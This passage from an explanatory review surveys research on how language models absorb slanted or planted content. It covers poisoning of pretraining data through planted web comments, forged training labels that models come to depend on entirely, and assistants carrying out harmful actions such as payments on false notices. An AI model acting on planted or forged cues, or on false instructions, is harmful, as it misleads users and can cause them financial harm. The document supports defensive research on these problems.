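With 14 groups, the program detects almost all pairs of documents that share 90 percent of their word sequences but only 5 percent of pairs that share half. A campaign that rewrites the same claim for each site will therefore mostly escape detection. Duplicates are still worth removing, since they made up 11.6 percent of the tokens collected for *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a small language model. But Slocum's team found that varied documents, which the filter is worst at catching, implant a false claim more deeply than paraphrases do.

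In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens to planted text on its way into a training set. They replaced real reader comments in archived web pages with slanted ones and ran the pages through an open filtering pipeline. Of the pages whose planted comments survived text extraction, 5.5 percent passed every filter, compared with 7.2 percent of pages with their original comments. The filters rejected most pages, but not because of the planted text, and removing duplicates made no difference. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. This step destroyed planted nonsense but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims.

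Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival. When this text made up 0.1 percent of the training tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Ordinary chat training reduced the gap to 2.6 points, although it wasn't designed to correct the slant. The gap shrank less in smaller models. The test compares the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, so it can't show whether chat training removed the preference or only stopped the model from expressing it.

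Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing a page with its earlier versions. These measures would catch text added by outsiders, but not propaganda that a state newspaper publishes on its own site.

Filters may also be most useful against errors that large models can handle anyway. Mohri and colleagues trained models of several sizes on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same sample. Models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough passes through the data, predicted other text best when trained on the unfiltered version. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled. The exception Mohri and colleagues name is false content that looks identical to good writing. They found little of it in Common Crawl, but they measured how well a model predicts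 other web text, and a false belief that is common on the web would not hurt that score. Krestnikov's small models likewise handled random errors far better than coherent ones.

A developer can instead remove whole subjects. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers sorted its Russian documents into 200 clusters and dropped those with keywords about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT people, about 5 percent of the total. This rule removes coherent propaganda on these subjects because it ignores whether a document looks well written. It also removes work by independent historians along with text from state broadcasters, so the model has to learn Russian history mostly from text in other languages, with whatever slant that text has.

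### Labelling each document with its source

Keeping a slanted document does less harm if the model knows who wrote it. *Steerable by Design* (2026) explains the effect with a simple formula. A model that has learned from several sources $f$ predicts the next word by averaging over them:

$$P(\text{word} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_f P(\text{word} \mid \text{text}, f)\,P(f \mid \text{text}).$$

Suppose company press releases complete "the river is" with "clean" 95 percent of the time and laboratory reports do so 30 percent of the time. If the text so far is equally likely to come from either source, the model gives "clean" a probability of 62.5 percent. If a few sentences of corporate prose raise the probability that the company is the source to 90 percent, the probability of "clean" rises to 88.5 percent, even though those sentences contain no evidence about the river. A model that receives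 the source as a separate input does not need to guess it from the style.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested a version of this that needs little extra computation. For the first 90 percent of pretraining, they put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They trained the model to predict only the text, not the domain. For the last 10 percent, they left the domains out so that the model would also work without them.

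A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Users could also steer it by putting a web address before a question. It answered 60.9 percent of common-sense questions correctly with the address of a trivia site, compared with 53.6 percent with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The addresses worked much like a request to write in the style of a given source, and invented ones such as factquizmaster.com helped too.

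The method still worked when Gao and colleagues replaced the addresses with scrambled codes, so they concluded that its main role is to group documents by source. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) similarly found that addresses sped up pretraining, while educational-quality scores and topic labels did not. The model thus learns what each source tends to write. It still needs an anchor to learn which source is right, and if a user asks a question without naming a source, it goes back to averaging.

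Labeling training text by source can make a model worse at inferring the source of short, unlabeled text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on artificial languages with varying grammars, and for some models they labeled each sentence with its grammar. Given the first five symbols of a sentence and no label, a model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81 percent of the time, while a model trained with full labels never did. With 25 symbols, the two did about equally well. If the source is always given in training, a model learns little about inferring it from small clues. This could matter for chatbots, because many of the questions they receive are short.

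Another risk is that someone could forge the labels. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions in which the label "(Reward: 5)" always marked the correct option. When they moved the label to a wrong option, the models chose that option in 97 to 100 percent of cases. Telling two of the models to ignore the label made almost no difference. Without any label, the models still got 72 to 78 percent right, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. The same thing happened with the meaningless word "Florp". These labels marked answers rather than sources, but the results show how completely a model can come to depend on a cue that never failed in training. To guard against forgery, *Steerable by Design* supplies its labels through a separate channel that the model can read but prompt writers cannot change. The cryptographic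 tag that Kawada and Kellis proposed serves the same purpose.

### What the SMeL Test says labels might add

*The SMeL Test* measures whether models use source labels they already understand. Its documents describe invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction, and each document has a matching web address. The prompt tells the model to discard untrustworthy sources. The table gives the failure rates for tests in which the unreliable source was fan fiction and any reliable source was the encyclopaedia.

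| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only the story has the answer | 99.8 | 71.3 | 99.8 |
| Answer correctly when the two disagree | 24.3 | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Leave the story's claims out of a summary | 29.5 | 6.7 | 48.7 |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose the encyclopaedia over the story, but it repeated the story's figure nearly every time when no better source was available. All the models could identify the more reliable sources. Gemini sometimes wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not factual, then included a grant programme from the story in its summary.

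The researchers suggest that pretraining is part of the problem, because models learn from undifferentiated text and have to tell sources apart by style. Pretraining with addresses might therefore help them treat sources differently. The researchers did not test this, and their results give some reason for doubt, since the models could already identify the source to distrust but did not discount it. However, Krasheninnikov's models learned less from a source after its label had proved unreliable, so labels in training can change how much a model learns from a source as well as what it can say about it. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025.

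### Training on an ideal reasoner's guesses

A developer could also train how a model updates its beliefs. The obvious method, giving the model evidence and rewarding the correct answer, can teach it to be surer than the evidence allows. Suppose a traveller picks a cheap direct flight over an expensive one with a stop. The choice does not show whether the traveller cared about price or stops. If the traveller next chooses an expensive direct flight, training on that answer rewards a certainty that the conversation did not support. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would sometimes recommend the wrong flight, but its recommendations would always follow from the evidence.

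In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of training. Over five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a user with fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price, then sees which flight the user preferred. One copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, and another on the user's true choices. The first copy agreed with the ideal reasoner in 84 percent of cases, the second in 69 percent, and the original model about as often as expected by chance.

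The researchers then used probes to read each copy's internal estimate of the user's preferences and measured its distance from the ideal reasoner's estimate. The distance was 0.25 for the copy with Bayesian training and 0.40 for the other. Assuming all preferences were equally likely would give a distance of more than 0.6. Both copies had therefore formed beliefs about the user, and the Bayesian-trained copy's were more accurate.

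To test whether the copies used these beliefs, the researchers overwrote them. They averaged the internal activity from conversations with users who, for example, strongly preferred short flights, and blended that average into the copies' activity during other conversations. A model that relies on its beliefs should change its recommendation when the new belief favors a different flight and keep it otherwise. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 50 percent on this test. The copy with Bayesian training scored 77 percent, and the copy trained on true choices scored 52 percent.

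Swapping beliefs between the copies showed that a copy's score depended on both the beliefs and how well it used them. The copy trained on true choices rose from 52 to 61 percent when given the Bayesian copy's beliefs, still below the 77 percent that the Bayesian copy scored with the same beliefs. The Bayesian copy fell to 61 percent when given the other copy's beliefs. When the researchers put each copy's own beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight, agreement with the ideal reasoner rose by only 2 points for the Bayesian copy and by 9 for the other, which had evidently learned more about the user than it used in its choices.

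This matters for biased evidence because models in Learn2Discern and the SMeL Test also failed to act on what they knew about sources. In Learn2Discern, telling models to treat the task as a Bayesian update did not solve that problem. Training might work better than an instruction, but nobody has shown that it does, since the flight task contains no dishonest source. Its only bad evidence was random user choices, and when three choices were random, both copies agreed with the ideal reasoner less often.

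The student also inherits the teacher's assumptions. A Bayesian teacher built on the assumption that a reporter announces every coin flip would train its student to trust a record with half the tails missing. The student reproduced the teacher's choices more accurately than its uncertainty, giving the flight it chose an average probability of 74 percent, where the ideal reasoner gave 46 percent.

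### Checking a belief against its neighbours

Consistency training starts from the idea that connected facts support one another. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, showed that a model can answer a question correctly every time it is asked and still be misled. They found 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy on those questions fell to 33.8 percent.

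They then asked about facts surrounding each answer. If the question is which mathematician held a certain office, the neighbouring facts might cover that person's career and research. The score for a belief is

$$S = p \times (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_m)^{1/m},$$

where $p$ is how often the model answers the main question correctly and $p_1$ to $p_m$ are the same figures for $m$ neighbouring questions. A model that always gets the main answer right, and gets two neighbours right every time and two half the time, scores 0.71.

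Beliefs with high scores held up better. With Qwen3-30B, misleading agents lowered accuracy by 17.6 percent for roughly the best-supported third of beliefs and by 28.8 percent for the worst-supported. The gap did not close in larger models. This gives Yudkowsky's argument some support, though models have probably also seen well-connected facts more often in training, which could explain part of the gap. The score also depends on an answer key, so if a partisan wrote the key, a model that had absorbed that partisan's whole ideology would score very well.

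Xu and colleagues also trained a model to hold new beliefs firmly. They took 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B did not know and taught it the answers in many phrasings. They then froze one copy as a teacher and trained a second copy to give the teacher's answer even when other text, related or irrelevant, came before the question. Under misleading context, the second copy answered 60.6 percent of questions correctly, compared with 30.9 and 33.4 percent for models taught the same facts in two ordinary ways.

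This procedure does not check whether the teacher's answers are correct. The student learns to give the same answer whatever it has just read, which is useful when the answer is correct and the text is misleading. Xu and colleagues warn that the method could equally protect wrong information from correction. Resistance to biased updating also requires accepting accurate corrections, which their stress tests did not measure because they contained only misleading context.

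### Treating statements as events to explain

A more radical remedy is to build a system with no goals of its own in the world. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, called "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero that year to develop it. One part of the system would propose theories that explain the data and give each a probability, and another would answer questions by weighing the answers that the theories imply.

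A Scientist AI would model the people who write about the river as well as the river itself, which is important when sources are biased. A language model learns to continue a press release, whereas a Scientist AI would record that the company said the river was clean and look for explanations of that statement. The river may be clean, or the company may say so regardless. If the second explanation fits the company's record well, the statement hardly changes the system's estimate, just as the learner that understood the company stayed near 29 percent.

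This is the right structure for the problem, but the system would still need measurements, proofs or experiments that do not depend on testimony, and these are scarce on many political subjects. Without them, honest sources and systematic liars could produce the same statements, and a preference for simpler theories doesn't help if both explanations are equally simple. There are also more possible theories than any computer can list, so Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate the calculation. Those networks could reintroduce errors that the exact calculation would avoid.

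Forecasting supplies an anchor directly, because events settle the score. A developer could reward a model for its performance in forecasting tournaments instead of for pleasing raters. With the Brier score, a model that gives an event probability $p$ pays a penalty of $(1-p)^2$ if it happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't. If the true chance is $q$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2,$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. For an event with a 70 percent chance, an honest forecast costs 0.21 on average and a forecast of 95 percent costs 0.27. Exaggerating in favour of a preferred side therefore loses points, whichever side it is.

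However, few ideological disputes end in an event that forecasts can be scored against. A forecasting tournament can't settle what caused a famine, or what would have happened under another government. One suggestion is to identify the habits of reasoning that produce good forecasts and reward them on questions that can't be scored, but these habits may not carry over. People who are very good at running companies, where they lose money by being wrong, can still hold confidently wrong opinions about politics, where their mistakes have little effect on them.

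The source used to score predictions may also be biased. Suppose a model is trained to predict whether official unemployment will fall below 5 percent. If the government alters the figures, the model is rewarded for predicting the altered figures. It could become very good at this and still be wrong about actual unemployment, unless other questions reward it for distinguishing the two. Training on past events would be faster than waiting for new ones, but the model may already have learned the outcomes.

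### Even-handedness as a company policy

Chatbot companies have mostly pursued the more modest aim of treating the two political sides alike. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic describes using reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a written list of character traits. One trait is to answer so that a reader could not identify the model as conservative or liberal.

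Anthropic measures the result with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains two requests for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A grading model checks whether both answers are equally thorough and engaged, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether either one is a refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94 percent of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97 percent, GPT-5 in 89 percent and Llama 4 in 66 percent. The grader was a Claude model, though Anthropic also checked the results with an OpenAI model.

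OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from neutral to strongly partisan. A grading model scores the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The standard comes from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, which makes objectivity the default. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal prompts reduced the objectivity of the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

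These tests detect real unequal treatment, such as a model writing a strong essay for one party and a weak one for the other. But a model that passes Anthropic's paired test can still favour one side when asked for its own answer, which is what the Washington Post asked for when it tested Claude Opus 4.8.

Even-handedness is also different from accuracy. Suppose one party says a river contains mercury, the other denies it, and every independent test has found mercury. On a test of even-handedness, a model gets full marks for writing equally persuasive essays for both sides or for presenting the question as open, and it may lose marks for correctly saying that the denial is false. It can also score well by repeating a mistake that both parties share. Even-handedness is a sensible standard for questions that no measurement could settle, such as whether to abolish the electoral college, but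 when the evidence is as clear as it is for the mercury, it rewards the party that disputes it.

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) ties balance more closely to evidence. Its program splits an answer into single claims and checks each against every document the model was given. It counts the claims that some documents support and others contradict, so acknowledging the disagreement improves an answer's score. Prompts asking for balance hardly helped. With the strongest such prompt, GPT-5.4-Mini's share of conflicted claims fell from 51.3 to 50.2 percent, while Qwen3-32B's rose from 53.9 to 55.8 percent. Showing a model the specific conflicts did make its answers more truthful on TruthfulQA. However, the score treats all documents alike, so anyone who can get one contrary page into the search results can make a settled claim look disputed.

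### When protection blocks a true correction

Each of these methods can also block accurate information. A filter that removes Russian documents about war removes the accurate ones too, and a model trained to resist changing its beliefs may fail to update on an article that would have corrected them.

Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, measured how defences affect responses to true and false information, using AI assistants that can send messages, make payments and edit calendars. The researchers wrote 196 false notices, for example about a changed deadline or a payment due, and paired each with a genuine notice from the same invented organisation. The assistant rated the notice's credibility and was then asked to act on it. In some trials, a warning about misinformation came first. The table shows how often the assistants carried out the request.

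| Model | False notice, no warning | False notice, warning | Genuine notice, no warning | Genuine notice, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

With Gemini 3.6 Flash, the warning prevented 22 harmful actions per 100 false notices, but it also prevented 41 useful actions per 100 genuine notices. A test using only false notices would have made it look like a great success. If one notice in ten is false, the warning is worth having only if a harmful action is at least about 17 times as bad as a missed useful one. For Gemma 2 27B, the threshold is about 3 times. The warning may therefore be clearly worthwhile when a notice asks for a password, but not when it announces a new meeting room.

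The warning did help the models distinguish false notices from genuine ones in their credibility ratings, but their actions followed those ratings only loosely. Without a warning, the models acted on 27 to 99 percent of the false notices they had rated untrustworthy. The rating step itself also reduced harmful actions, which rose by 15 percentage points on average when Kanaan and colleagues left it out. A test that always asks for a rating first will therefore make an assistant look safer than it is in ordinary use.

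Kanaan and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine notices paired with the requested action. This reduced harmful actions on real scams and false claims that the models had not trained on, but it also reduced useful actions, by an amount that differed between the models. The protection weakened when nobody asked the models for a rating.

Learn2Discern and Tran's test of Qwen2.5-7B also offer the model both right and wrong answers, so they measure whether it accepts good corrections as well as whether it resists bad ones. The SMeL Test does this only partly. Its contradiction task requires a model to use the good source, but a model that refused every question would get full marks for ignoring dubious sources. The tests of neighbouring facts offer no true corrections. Researchers could easily test Xu and colleagues' training method this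 way by using it to teach a model a false baking temperature, then showing the model a reliable cookbook. If the model kept the false figure as firmly as it kept true facts under misleading context, the training would have made its beliefs harder to change without making them more likely to be true.
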